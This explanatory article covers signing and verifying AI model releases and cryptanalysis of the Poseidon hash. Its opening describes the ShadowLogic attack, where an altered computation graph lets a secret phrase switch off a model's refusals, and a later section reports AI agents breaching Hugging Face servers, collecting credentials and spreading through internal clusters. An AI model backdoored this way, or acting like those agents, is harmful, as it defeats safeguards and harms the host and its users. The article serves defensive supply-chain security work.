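The computation graph is the easiest part to overlook. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) altered the graphs of two small language models, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, without changing the learned weights. A secret phrase in the prompt then switched off the models' refusals. On a standard set of harmful requests, the attack's success rate rose from zero to 62% for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama. Without the phrase, the models' replies looked normal and took only about 1.2% longer. A digest of the weights would still have matched the original. Schulz and colleagues therefore recommend hashing or signing the full graph, so that any added or reordered operation causes a mismatch.

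Many releases contain no graph file, so the downloader's software builds the graph from the configuration. Anyone who records a successful check should therefore also note that software's version. A manifest also cannot cover processing after download. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that optimizing a downloaded model can change its behaviour.

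A publisher could sign each file separately, but Red Hat points out that users could then mix and match signed files. An attacker could pair this month's weights with last year's chat template, and every signature would still be valid. Packing everything into one signed archive prevents this, but then the publisher has to hash and redistribute the whole archive after a one-line change to the configuration. With a manifest, the publisher signs a few kilobytes of text that ties the files together, and after a small edit rehashes only the edited file. Sites often offer the same model in several formats, and the Coalition for Secure AI notes that a manifest also lets people check only the files they use.

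### Signing a release

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard format for such manifests. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed the format with companies including Google and NVIDIA.

The publisher starts with a clean copy of the release folder, because the signing tool lists nearly everything in it. The tool hashes each file and lists its path and digest. It puts the list into a fixed form, since a change in spacing alone would change the list's digest. A standard envelope called DSSE holds the list and its signature. Before signing, the software prefixes the list with its type and length, which prevents the kind of ambiguity that lets two different Merkle trees share a root. An outer layer called a Sigstore bundle adds whatever else a checker needs, such as a certificate.

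The result is a detached signature, a single small file that the publisher places beside the model. It leaves the model's own files unchanged, so it works for every file format.

Publishers can sign with an ordinary private key or with a company certificate, but someone then has to guard that key for years. By default, the signing tool uses Sigstore, a free public service that replaces the long-lived key with a login:

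1. The tool creates a new pair of keys for this one signature.
2. The publisher logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues a token naming the account. An automated build system can obtain a token in its own name.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*.
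4. The tool signs the manifest and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log and returns a proof of the entry, which the tool stores in the bundle.

The certificate soon expires, but the signature remains usable because the log records the signing time. A checker only has to confirm that the certificate was valid then.

The log is a Merkle tree whose operator may only add entries. With a billion entries, a proof that the log contains a given signature takes 960 bytes. The operator can also prove that yesterday's tree forms the beginning of today's, so anyone who kept yesterday's root can detect whether the operator has deleted or rewritten an old entry.

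Google overstates the log's protection when it argues that the log rules out split-view attacks, in which a publisher shows different models to different people, and that every user therefore gets exactly the same model. A publisher can sign two models under one name and send each to a different customer. Both signatures appear in the log, where anyone who looks can find them, but a customer who checks a single download sees only one. A dishonest log operator could also show different trees to different people, who wouldn't detect this unless they compared the trees' roots.

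The log is just as useful for catching impostors, if somebody reads it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the signing tool's documentation, tells publishers to watch the log for signatures under their own identity that they didn't make. When that version came out in October 2025, Sigstore was still developing a program to do this automatically.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that publishers sign a model as soon as it exists, because an insider could alter the weights between the end of training and publication. A second signature at publication records which version the company meant to release.

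### Checking a download

A downloader needs to learn the expected signer's identity beforehand from a source other than the download page. In the Coalition for Secure AI's procedure, the software first confirms that the organisation accepts the signer's identity, then verifies the signature, and then hashes the files.

Suppose a developer called Alder releases a small model, Heron, as five files. Alder has announced that it signs its releases as release@alder.example, a Google account. The digests below are invented and shortened to fit the page; a real checker compares all 64 characters.

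| File | Digest in the signed manifest |
|---|---|
| weights-1.safetensors | 4be1…90c7 |
| weights-2.safetensors | d07f…3a12 |
| config.json | 8c55…e1f0 |
| tokenizer.json | 21a9…7b4d |
| chat_template.jinja | f36e…05c8 |

A checker that explains its decisions could print the following for four different downloads.

| Download | Signature and log proof | Listed files that match | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
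| Untouched | Valid | 5 of 5 | Accepted |
| Chat template changed | Valid | 4 of 5 | Rejected: chat_template.jinja has digest 77b0…c2e9, manifest lists f36e…05c8 |
| File loader.py added | Valid | 5 of 5 | Rejected: loader.py is not in the manifest |
| Chat template changed, new manifest signed by an impostor | Valid | 5 of 5 | Rejected: signer is release@a1der.example, expected release@alder.example |

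An attacker who changes the template could also edit its line in the manifest to match, but the manifest would then fail the check against Alder's signature.

A program that checks only the files listed in the manifest will miss the added file, loader.py. It finds five correct files and reports success, but the model-loading software may later find loader.py in the folder and run it. The checker must therefore also confirm that every file in the folder is listed in the manifest, apart from a short, fixed list of exceptions. One exception is the signature file, because it cannot contain its own digest. Sigstore's tool also skips Git's version-control files by default.

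The impostor has registered a domain with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, opened an account there and produced a valid signature. Everything in the download is consistent, so a user can detect the forgery only by comparing the signer's identity with the expected one.

The error message from a failed check can be misleading. Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 2B, confirmed that it passed verification, and then deleted config.json. The tool's next check failed with "Signature mismatch", although the signature was intact and only the folder had changed. Comparing the signed list of digests with one computed from the current files shows which file is responsible.

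A file can also change after a successful check. The Coalition for Secure AI advises downloaders to check once when the files arrive and ideally again just before the software loads them into memory. The second check adds only a few minutes, even for a 140-gigabyte model.

### Who signs today

NVIDIA was the first of the large catalogues to sign its models. Since March 2025, it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025). OpenSSF announced version 1.0 of the signing tool on 4 April 2025. Google, which developed the tool with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, described this as the first stable version, but the package for version 1.1.1 was still labelled "alpha" six months later. OpenSSF also reports that Google's model site Kaggle has integrated the format and tried a prototype that signs models automatically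 during upload. Automatic signing saves authors work, but it cannot reveal tampering that happened before the upload.

Signatures are much harder to find on Hugging Face. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced that automated build systems could upload models without a stored secret. Thieves therefore have one fewer secret to steal and use to replace a developer's files. This method identifies the uploader to Hugging Face but doesn't give downloaders a signature to check. IBM announced signed weights with its Granite 4.0 models in October 2025, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta do not appear to have announced anything similar.

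A company that wants to use an unsigned model can examine a copy and sign it under its own name, as Red Hat did with Granite. The company can then detect later changes to that copy, but it still won't know whether the original download was genuine. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA, in their October 2026 guidance, tell companies to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

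An intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how much downloaders rely on the host. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents gained control of a server, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that it hosts). It made a firmer claim about its own container images and software packages, which it said it had verified as clean.

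Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later, more precise statement from the company, which said that the intruders had accessed the contents of five datasets and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but most downloaders have to take the company's word for it, because an intruder could have changed the digests displayed on the site along with the files. If a developer had signed its files under an identity outside the site, downloaders could have checked them for themselves.

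### From single releases to lineage

Signed claims about a model can cover its digest, how it was made or its properties. The Coalition for Secure AI describes three levels of maturity for organisations that make these claims. At the first level, they sign each model as a sealed package. At the second, they link the signatures of related models, so that users can trace a fine-tuned model back to its base model. At the third, they sign structured records of a model's training and properties, which software can check against a company's rules before accepting the model.

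The OpenSSF format currently serves the first level. Maruseac and colleagues reserved a section of it for additional information and promised support later.

C2PA, a standards body best known for its labels on the origin of images, has published advice that reaches the second level. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats a fine-tuned model as a product with two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning data, each of which can have its own digest and signed record. The same applies to a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only with its base model. For a format that stores the graph and parameters in separate files, the guidance lists a digest for each, which would expose a change to the graph alone. But one of its printed examples labels the parameter file's digest as SHA-1, which no longer protects users from a dishonest publisher.

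Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposed signed records for the whole life of a model, from training data to replies. This is an individual's draft, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, with an expiry date of 2 October 2026. Its record for a quantized model contains digests of the original weights, the converted weights and the conversion program, along with the largest error in each layer. A verifier would reject a conversion with unusually large errors.

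This would catch somebody who passes off an unrelated model as a quantized version of a famous one. It is less convincing against another threat on the draft's list, a model that seems harmless in full precision but misbehaves once quantized, because such a model need not produce large errors. The draft's weight signature also covers only the weight tensors, so it would still be valid after a change like the one in *ShadowLogic*.

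### How a bad release passes the check

Anyone with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account can get a Sigstore certificate, so the word "signed" on a download page means little by itself. Sigstore's tool therefore requires the user to name both the signer's expected identity and the login provider. The provider matters because another one might confirm the same email address after weaker checks. For an automated build, the identity is a code repository, a workflow file and a branch. Anyone who can edit that workflow on that branch can sign as the developer and pass the check.

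Names are another weakness, because a command that downloads "main" or "latest" fetches whatever the label points to that day, and the account's owner or an intruder can move the label. Two colleagues who run the same command a week apart may receive different models, both correctly signed. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) recommends tying every claim about a model to a digest of its content, which removes the ambiguity of labels and file names. A team can record the SHA-256 digest of the signed manifest and refuse any download whose manifest has a different digest.

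An account name can also change hands. If a developer closes its account and the site lets someone else register the name, every program that still requests the old developer's model will receive the newcomer's files. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks demonstrated this in 2025 through model catalogues run by Google and Microsoft. The newcomer normally cannot sign as the old developer, so checking the signer stops the attack. That check may fail if the signing identity also depends on a name that someone can take over. For example, whoever buys a lapsed internet domain can receive its email and open accounts with those addresses, and a GitHub workflow identity contains the organisation's name. Companies that depend on a model should therefore keep their own copy and the digest of its manifest.

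An attacker can also use a genuine signature. Suppose Alder discovers that version 1 of Heron leaks passwords and releases version 2. Anyone who controls a download site can keep serving version 1 as the current model, with Alder's original signature, and every check in the example above will succeed. The manifest proves that Alder released these files, but not that they are still current. Software-update systems solve this with a second signed statement, which names the current version and expires after a few days or weeks. A downloader who gets no fresh statement knows something is wrong. Until model publishers offer the same, users have to get the current version's digest from the developer, or at least compare the signing date in the log with the date of the latest release.

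Theft of a signing key is more serious, since the thief can sign anything. The Coalition for Secure AI gives this as a reason to prefer short-lived certificates and cites the SolarWinds attack as an example. But short-lived certificates wouldn't have helped there, because the intruders planted their code in the company's build system and the company signed the result itself. They also don't help when someone takes over the account that a publisher uses to log in, although the log will then contain an entry that the publisher can discover.

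The log also helps users recover from a theft. If a thief had access to an account from 3 May, users can reject signatures logged from that date onwards and keep the earlier ones. If a key is used without a log, a thief can write any date into a signature, so users have to distrust everything the key ever signed unless they have other evidence of when they received it. Sharif's draft limits the damage by keeping a root key in protected hardware for years and using it to authorise model-signing keys that are valid for a few months. It explains how to revoke the keys that sign a model's replies, but not the keys that sign its weights.

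With some file formats, it matters that users check the signature before they open the model. Pickle, long the usual format for PyTorch models, can run arbitrary code as a file loads, so a user who checks the signature afterwards may already have run an attacker's program. Even a valid signature on a pickle file only identifies whose code will run, and doesn't show that the code is safe. Formats such as safetensors hold numbers and a description of them, with no code, and the coalition suggests that companies may ban pickle. Scanning is a weaker defence. Help Net Security quotes F5 Labs, a security research group, as warning that scans by the hosting site do not guarantee safety.

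Files that look like plain settings can be just as dangerous. The intruders at Hugging Face got in with a malicious dataset that ran code on the company's servers through both a loading script and a template hidden in the dataset's configuration. Configuration files and templates therefore belong in the manifest, even though they are tiny compared with the weights.

### Deciding whether to load a model

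A valid signature does not show that a model is safe. If a developer trains a backdoor into a model, deliberately or because somebody poisoned the training data, and then signs the model, the signature will still be valid. The Coalition for Secure AI states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and asks publishers to test their models as well.

Tan and colleagues propose combining the available evidence at a gate that every model must pass before it enters a company's systems. In their example, a team downloads weights from an unknown signer in a format that can run code. The gate scans the files and quarantines the model because the evidence is insufficient. It records what is missing, so that the team can ask for a signature or convert the weights to a safer format. If a trial run in an isolated environment shows unexpected network connections, the gate blocks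 the model. This is a position paper, and Tan and colleagues have yet to test the gate on known malicious models. Because no such gate can detect every backdoor, they also recommend running admitted models with few permissions and limited network access.

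## Algebraic attacks on hash functions built for zero-knowledge proofs

Anyone who downloads a model can check its files against the manifest. When a developer keeps the weights secret, outsiders have to rely on a commitment and on zero-knowledge proofs about it. Each proof must show that the weights used in the calculation are the ones in the commitment, so the developer has to prove the hashing as well as the model's arithmetic. Proving SHA-256 has long required a lot of computation, so cryptographers have designed other hash functions that are easier to prove. The best known is Poseidon. It consists of a few simple equations, which reduces the computation needed for a proof, but attackers can try to break the hash by solving those equations.

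### Why SHA-256 is expensive to prove

Most proof systems calculate in a finite field, usually the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 with arithmetic modulo a prime p. In the most common format, the prover describes a calculation as a list of constraints of the form L₁ × L₂ = L₃, where each L is a sum of variables with fixed coefficients. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of constraints. Additions need no extra constraints because they fit inside an L, but every multiplication of two variables needs one.

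SHA-256 does little arithmetic of this kind. It mostly moves and combines individual bits, and the prover has to give each bit its own variable b, with the constraint b × (b − 1) = 0 forcing it to be 0 or 1. The XOR of two bits a and b becomes a + b − 2ab, which requires another multiplication. Ivezic (2026) writes in *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* that one step of SHA-256, which handles 64 bytes, can take tens of thousands of constraints.

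Poseidon works directly on field elements. In the version that Grassi, Khovratovich and colleagues (2021) propose in *Poseidon* for 128-bit security, one step handles almost as much data as a step of SHA-256 but needs 243 constraints instead of 20,000. Hashing 140 gigabytes of weights therefore takes about 530 billion constraints with Poseidon and more than 40 trillion with SHA-256. On an ordinary processor, however, Poseidon is much slower. At the 0.033 milliseconds per step that they report, one core would take about 20 hours to hash the same weights, compared with 70 seconds for SHA-256.

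### How Poseidon works

Poseidon is a sponge, like SHA-3. Its state is a row of t field elements, divided into two parts called the rate and the capacity. To hash a file, a program adds a chunk of data to the rate, scrambles the whole state with a fixed permutation, and repeats both steps until the data runs out. It then reads the digest from the rate. New data never goes directly into the capacity. A capacity of c bits limits the security to c/2 bits, so about 128-bit security requires a capacity of one element in a 255-bit field, or about eight elements in a 31-bit field.

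The permutation consists of many rounds. Each round adds a fixed constant to every element, raises elements to a small power α, and multiplies the state by a t × t matrix. The exponent α is the smallest that makes the power map reversible, which requires α and p − 1 to have no common factor. It is usually 3, 5 or 7, depending on the field. Only the power map is nonlinear, and without it anyone could solve for an input by Gaussian elimination.

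The power map acts on every element in a full round but on only one in a partial round. The 128-bit version with three elements has four full rounds, then 57 partial rounds, then four more full rounds, which makes 3 × 8 + 57 = 81 powers. Each fifth power takes three multiplications (for x², x⁴ and x⁵), which gives the 243 constraints. The full rounds protect mainly against statistical attacks, which track how differences between two inputs spread through the state. The partial rounds make the equations harder to solve while adding only three constraints each.

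The matrix is MDS (maximum distance separable), which means that every square submatrix is invertible. If a nonzero input has w nonzero elements, the output therefore has at least t + 1 − w nonzero elements. An attacker who changes one element of the input thus changes every element of the output.

Grassi and colleagues set the number of rounds by calculating how many each known attack could break, then adding two full rounds and 7.5% more partial rounds. They describe the size of this margin as arbitrary.

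Poseidon2 followed in 2023. In 31-bit fields the state needs 16 or 24 elements, and multiplying it by a large matrix becomes slow. Poseidon2 uses a simpler matrix built from 4 × 4 blocks, with 2M on the diagonal and M everywhere else. This matrix is faster but not MDS. Poseidon2 also multiplies the state by this matrix once before the first round.

### The CICO problem

Researchers usually measure attacks on Poseidon with the constrained-input constrained-output (CICO) problem. In CICO-k, the attacker must find an input with zeros in k given positions whose output also has zeros in k given positions, and can choose the other t − k input elements freely. Trying inputs at random takes about p^k attempts.

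Solving a CICO problem closely resembles a real forgery. Suppose a developer has published the digest T for model A and wants model B to have the same digest. The developer feeds all but the last chunk of B into the sponge. The capacity now has some known value that the last chunk can't change, and the output must equal T. Finding a suitable chunk is a CICO problem with other constants in place of the zeros. The chunk would be only a few numbers long, so the developer could hide it in an unused tensor. A proof that every weight fits in 16 bits would make this harder, because a value obtained by solving equations in a 31-bit field has only about a 1 in 2^15 chance of fitting.

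Two different inputs that have the same capacity value and give the same digest form a collision. An attacker who can find several solutions to one CICO problem therefore also has collisions, but there may be easier ways to find them, since the shared digest can be any value.

Merkle trees often use the permutation in compression mode instead, which adds the input to the output and keeps part of the result. The difficulty of the CICO problem is a less reliable guide to security in this mode. Grassi, Koschatko and Rechberger (2025) showed in *Poseidon and Neptune* that for Neptune, a hash function related to Poseidon, finding a preimage in compression mode can be easier than solving the corresponding CICO problem.

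### A small example

Let p = 101. Cubing is reversible because 3 and 100 have no common factor. The state has two elements, the matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the two full rounds use constants (5, 1) and (1, 3). The attacker wants an input (x, 0) whose second output element is 0.

Adding the first constants gives (x + 5, 1). Cubing gives (u, 1), where u = (x + 5)³, and the matrix turns this into (u + 1, u + 2). Adding the second constants gives (u + 2, u + 5). After cubing and mixing, the second element is

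(u + 2)³ + 2(u + 5)³ = 3(u³ + 12u² + 54u + 86) mod 101.

Because u is a cube, this is a polynomial of degree 9 in x. Trying all 101 values of x gives a single root, x = 2. The state then runs from (2, 0) through (7, 1), (40, 1), (41, 42), (42, 45) and (55, 23) to (78, 0).

The attacker can save work by solving for u first, because the equation in u leaves out the first round and has degree 3 instead of 9. This cubic has the root u = 40, and since 7³ = 343 = 40 mod 101, x + 5 must be 7. The method works because the second element was constant when it went through the first power map.

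With R rounds, the degree is normally α^R. Forty rounds of cubing give a degree of 3^40, or about 2^63, and storing that many four-byte coefficients would take nearly 50 exabytes. Skipping one round cuts the degree by two thirds, to 3^39. With two unknowns and two equations, the number of possible solutions grows with the product of the two degrees, so skipping a round divides that number by nine.

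Good algorithms find a root in time roughly proportional to the polynomial's degree, apart from logarithmic factors, so a larger field alone does not stop the attack, even though a 255-bit field has far too many values of x to try them all. The hash therefore needs enough rounds to make the degree too large for these algorithms. In the 128-bit version with three elements, 65 rounds of fifth powers give a degree of 5^65, or about 2^151.

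### The bounty programme

The Ethereum Foundation, which funds research for the Ethereum blockchain, wanted to use Poseidon in a future version of the network that would resist quantum computers. In November 2024 it began offering rewards for attacks on weakened versions of Poseidon. Khovratovich (2026), in *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026*, puts the total budget at more than $1.5 million, including grants. Ivezic calculates a total of about $1.36 million from the announced maximums and notes that the foundation has not published what it spent. Khovratovich is one of Poseidon's designers, who took no part in deciding the awards.

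The 2025 bounties offered $130,000 for solving CICO on versions with few rounds. Khovratovich lists ten successful claims worth $69,000. The most effective method, shown in the small example, was to write the output as a polynomial in one unknown and find a root. It reached 9 partial rounds in a 255-bit field and 10 in a 64-bit field called Goldilocks. Nobody claimed the prizes for 11 and 16 partial rounds in the larger field or 13 in Goldilocks.

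For 2026, the foundation offered another $150,000 for attacks on the original Poseidon over KoalaBear, a 31-bit prime that many proof systems use. Researchers solved a version with six full and six partial rounds in April and submitted a solution for eight partial rounds in May. The prize for ten partial rounds was still open then.

A separate prize of $992,000 covered partial collisions in the version with all its rounds. Somebody claimed the first $32,000 in April 2026 with two inputs whose outputs agreed on three elements. Three KoalaBear elements have about 93 bits, so an ordinary birthday search finds such a match after about 2^46.5 hashes, and the result need not mean that Poseidon has a weakness. A match on four elements, worth $64,000, would take about 2^62 hashes, similar to the fastest published collision attack on SHA-1. The top prize, $512,000, was for seven elements.

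### Methods for solving the equations

Some attacks speed up root-finding. Sanso and Vitto (2025), in *Attacking Poseidon via Graeffe-Based Root-Finding over NTT-Friendly Fields*, use the Graeffe transform. Multiplying P(x) by P(−x) gives a polynomial with only even powers of x. As a polynomial in x², it has the squares of P's roots as its roots. In a field where p − 1 is divisible by a large power of two, each squaring halves the number of values that a nonzero root could have. For KoalaBear, p − 1 is 127 × 2^24, so only 127 possible values remain after 24 squarings. The attacker tests these and recovers the original root using derivatives carried through the calculation. Sanso and Vitto showed that the method works in practice on reduced-round bounty instances, but it does not lower the degree of the polynomial.

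When two coordinates are fixed, the attacker has two equations in two unknowns. A resultant combines them into one equation in one unknown. For example, y = x² and y = 6 − x have a common solution only where x² + x − 6 = 0. The same method works for large polynomials, but the resultant takes much more computation to find. In *Claiming bounties on small scale Poseidon and Poseidon2 instances* (2026), Bak, Bariant and colleagues used resultants to solve the first three challenges on each of two 31-bit versions of Poseidon2. They also used ordinary root-finding to solve the first two challenges on Poseidon in a 255-bit field, although another team had already claimed the first. All these versions had far fewer rounds than the designers recommend.

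For larger systems, the attacker can compute a Gröbner basis, an equivalent set of equations that can be solved for one unknown at a time, much like the result of Gaussian elimination on linear equations. The attacker can add a new unknown after each power map, which keeps every equation simple but increases the number of equations. The amount of computation depends on the highest degree that appears during the calculation, which is difficult to predict.

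Ashur, Buschman and Mahzoun (2023) found that this degree grows more slowly with additional rounds than the designers had assumed, and suggested that the recommended number of rounds is too small in some cases. Grassi, Koschatko and Rechberger, two of whom helped design Poseidon, partly agreed. They found that the original analysis had set the necessary number of rounds too low for some versions and too high for others, but they confirmed Poseidon's overall security against the attacks they studied. *Strengthening trust in the cryptographic algorithm "Poseidon"*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, similarly reports that a project there found no sign of weakness in the parameters that matter most in practice, but that less common ones can be weaker than earlier work predicted.

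### Skipping rounds and cancelling degrees

Other attacks choose the input so that the equations have a lower degree from the start. Substituting u for (x + 5)³ is the simplest case. In a wider state with an MDS matrix, an attacker can choose the free inputs so that the elements entering the first power map are either constant or multiples of the same expression x + c. After the power map, each varying element is a multiple of (x + c)^α, which becomes the new unknown. According to *Round skips for Poseidon* (Rodríguez García, 2026), this standard trick removes only the first round.

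Poseidon2's matrix lets the attacker continue. Suppose a state of 16 elements is divided into four blocks, and the varying part of the input is (0, X, −X, 0). The matrix turns it into (0, MX, −MX, 0), because the contributions of X and −X to the outer blocks cancel. The attacker chooses the constant parts of the input so that the two middle blocks are still exact opposites after the round constants are added. The exponent is odd, so the power map preserves this relation and gives (0, Y, −Y, 0). The attacker can then treat Y as the new unknowns and repeat the process in the next round. However, each round uses up four free inputs, and suitable constant parts may not exist.

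Merz and Rodríguez García (2026), in *Skipping Class*, applied this method to preimages and collisions as well as CICO. For one recommended 128-bit parameter set, their collision attack takes 2^106 times less computation than the best earlier algebraic one. It still does not bring the hash below its claimed security level, because the designers left a large enough margin. Merz and Rodríguez García suggest a change that would block the attack without slowing the hash.

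*Poseidon2b is secure!* (2026), a post on Ethereum's research forum, is a reason to give the state size when quoting the factor of 2^106. The figure is for a version of Poseidon2b, the variant for binary fields, with a state of 24 elements. The post's author uses a version with four elements, to which the round-skipping method doesn't apply. The closest attack in the paper would take about 2^410 steps against that version.

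The foundation moved its 2026 bounties from Poseidon2 back to the original Poseidon because of this attack. Khovratovich gives an informal proof that skipping four rounds is impossible with an MDS matrix. Such a skip would need a nonzero input to the matrix where the input and output have at most t nonzero elements in total, but an MDS matrix always gives at least t + 1. He leaves open whether an attacker can skip three.

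Degree annihilation keeps the rounds in the equation but reduces how much they raise its degree. For example, (v + 1)³ and v³ both have degree 3, but their difference, 3v² + 3v + 1, has degree 2. *Top Gun* (Sanso and Vitto, 2026) adds conditions on the input that make leading terms cancel in this way as the state passes through the partial rounds. Finding inputs that meet these conditions requires solving further equations, so the method helps only if those are easier to solve. It led to new CICO-2 attacks on reduced-round versions but did not break the recommended ones.

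Subspace restriction exploits the partial rounds, where only one element goes through the power map. If the inputs vary only in directions that leave this element constant, the round does not raise the degree. In *How to Attack Poseidon via Smart Subspace Restriction*, Bhati, Tariq and Ashur (2026) showed how to bypass one full round and the next t − 2k partial rounds, which is 22 partial rounds for CICO-1 with 24 elements. They attacked a KoalaBear version with one full round at the start, 23 partial rounds and four full rounds at the end. By their count, only five of these rounds still raise the degree, which gives a degree of 3^5 = 243.

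This attack covers 28 of the recommended version's 31 rounds. The missing three are full rounds at the start, which mix the inputs before the attacker can confine them, so the attack is further from success than the count suggests. With two full rounds at the start, the CICO-1 attack reaches only 14 partial rounds. With three, Bhati and colleagues computed a Gröbner basis in under five minutes for a version with eight partial rounds and no full rounds at the end. For ten partial rounds and three final full rounds, they lowered the estimate for the step that needs the most computation from 2^560 to 2^121 bit operations. Despite this large theoretical gain, random search is still much faster, solving CICO-1 in a 31-bit field after about 2^31 attempts. Random search is infeasible against a real digest, which fixes about eight elements, and Bhati and colleagues report no attack on that case.

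### A matrix with a trapdoor

An attacker who chooses the matrix can go much further. In *Slipway*, Vitto (2026) built a matrix and a family of inputs together for a KoalaBear version with 16 elements and all 28 rounds. The inputs pass through the first four full rounds and the next 14 partial rounds without adding to the degree, so the resulting polynomials have degree 3^10, or 59,049, instead of the usual 3^28. Vitto found a common root of these polynomials, which gives a complete CICO-2 solution. The matrix is MDS and passes the relevant checks that Poseidon's designers prescribe.

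The attack doesn't affect the standard matrices, because their entries come from a public generator with a fixed starting value. Grassi and colleagues already warned that attackers who can freely choose the constants or the matrix may be able to break the hash. Getting from a solution for two elements to a collision on a full digest would also take further work. But a dishonest developer could prepare a custom version of Poseidon this way and use it to commit to a model, and an auditor who ran only the designers' checks would miss the weakness. The auditor should regenerate the constants and the matrix and compare them with those in the developer's software.

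### How much margin remains

The table compares the largest versions that these attacks have solved with the recommended number of rounds.

| Version | Problem | Rounds attacked | Recommended rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255-bit field, 3 elements, fifth powers | CICO-1 | 9 partial | 8 full, 57 partial |
| KoalaBear, 16 elements, cubes | CICO | 6 full, 8 partial | 8 full, 20 partial |
| KoalaBear, 24 elements, cubes | CICO-1 | 5 full, 23 partial | 8 full, 23 partial |
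| KoalaBear, 24 elements, cubes | CICO-2 | 5 full, 20 partial | 8 full, 23 partial |

Nobody has published a practical attack on a recommended version of Poseidon with all its rounds, and several of the people who found the new attacks say that the recommended versions remain unbroken. Automated research hasn't changed this so far. Ivezic reports that Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for attacks on Poseidon and found an improvement of less than a factor of ten, though Anthropic has not released a paper on this.

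Critics find the absence of a break less reassuring, because Poseidon is young and estimates of its security keep changing. Ivezic notes that the foundation describes existing estimates for Gröbner basis attacks as very imprecise on its grant page. In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, said that problems found in Poseidon2 might require more rounds or a return to the original Poseidon. Rothblum, a cryptographer on the programme's advisory board, argues that the algebraic structure of such functions has repeatedly enabled attacks. Khovratovich himself regards both quantum attacks and attacks on proofs that use Poseidon to generate the verifier's questions as largely unexplored.

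The lack of any practical attack is fairly reassuring for a proof that someone checks today and then discards, but less so for a weight commitment that has to stay binding for ten years. Merz and Rodríguez García reduced the computation needed for one attack by a factor of 2^106 in a single paper, and nobody can say with much confidence how large the next improvement will be.

### Ethereum returns to standard hashes

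On 13 August 2026, the Ethereum Foundation researcher Justin Drake announced that the foundation was abandoning Poseidon as a hash for Ethereum's base layer and would use SHA or BLAKE instead. His main reason was performance. Exame's *Ethereum faz grande mudança em cripto* (2026) reports that he wrote that standard functions such as SHA-2 and BLAKE2s could now match Poseidon inside a SNARK, a short proof that is quick to check. He cited a rate of about a million hashes a second on a laptop, around 100 times slower than ordinary hashing. BTC-ECHO's *Quanten-Gefahr* also quotes him as saying that there was no longer any reason to wait years for the security analysis of Poseidon to mature.

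The foundation had paused the collision prize on 1 August. Ivezic stresses that no attack forced the decision, that it concerned plans and not a running system, and that projects already using Poseidon do not have to change.

The new proof systems work in binary fields, where 1 + 1 = 0. XOR is then addition, which takes almost no work to prove, and AND is multiplication. Bünz, Rothblum and Wang (2026) built such a system, *Flock*, for proving large batches of standard hashes. On one core of an Apple M4 Max, proving takes less than 250 times as long as computing the hashes. Rothblum adds that the hashes were computed without the processor's special SHA instructions, and that using them would make the gap larger. For SHA-256, Flock is more than nine times faster than Binius64, the previous best.

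The times below are rough estimates for model weights, based on Flock's published rates and assuming those rates hold for a batch of this size.

| Function | Steps proved per second on one core | Data per step | Time to prove the hashing of 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLAKE3 | 82,100 | 64 bytes | 8 hours |
| Keccak-256 | 30,700 | 136 bytes | 9 hours |
| SHA-256 | 42,100 | 64 bytes | 14 hours |

With ten cores, Flock proves more than 660,000 BLAKE3 steps a second, which would cut eight hours to about one. Flock is still a research prototype, and Rothblum advises against using it in production. It can only prove repeated runs of one fixed circuit, not arbitrary programs.

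In November the foundation's researchers specifically recommended Keccak-256, which differs from the standard SHA3-256 only in how it pads the input. Danga (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* that Ethereum already uses this function. CryptoPotato's *Ethereum Researchers Recommend Keccak-256 as Core Post-Quantum Hash* lists the alternatives they considered. BLAKE3 was the fastest, but cryptographers have studied it less. The researchers accepted slower proofs in return for Keccak-256's wide security margin and almost 20 years of analysis.

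### Choosing a hash for a weight commitment

Poseidon has no advantage over SHA-256 or SHA-3 unless somebody will prove statements about the weights.

If the commitment has to support proofs, the choice of hash depends on the rest of the proof system. Running a model is mainly multiplication and addition, which suits a prime field, while Flock is fast because it uses binary fields. A developer who wants to prove both the model's arithmetic and a standard hash may therefore have to connect two different systems. If the model's arithmetic already uses the field Poseidon was designed for, Rothblum's objection that Poseidon is efficient only in that field matters little.

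The time needed to check a proof can matter too. *Poseidon2b is secure!* cites a benchmark in which proving took 0.43 seconds for Keccak and 0.56 seconds for Poseidon2b, but checking took 47 milliseconds for Keccak and under 7 for Poseidon2b. Someone else in the discussion doubted that the two circuits were equally well optimised. If thousands of customers each check a proof, a sevenfold difference could decide which hash to use.

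A developer who does choose Poseidon can reduce the risk with little overhead. The original version with an MDS matrix avoids the round-skipping attacks that led the foundation to move away from Poseidon2. Ten more partial rounds would add 30 constraints to the 243 in the three-element version, or about 12%. The developer should publish the field, the number of elements, the exponent, the rounds, the matrix, the mode and the digest length, because an auditor can't determine from the name "Poseidon" alone which attacks apply. In a 31-bit field, the capacity and the digest each need about eight elements.

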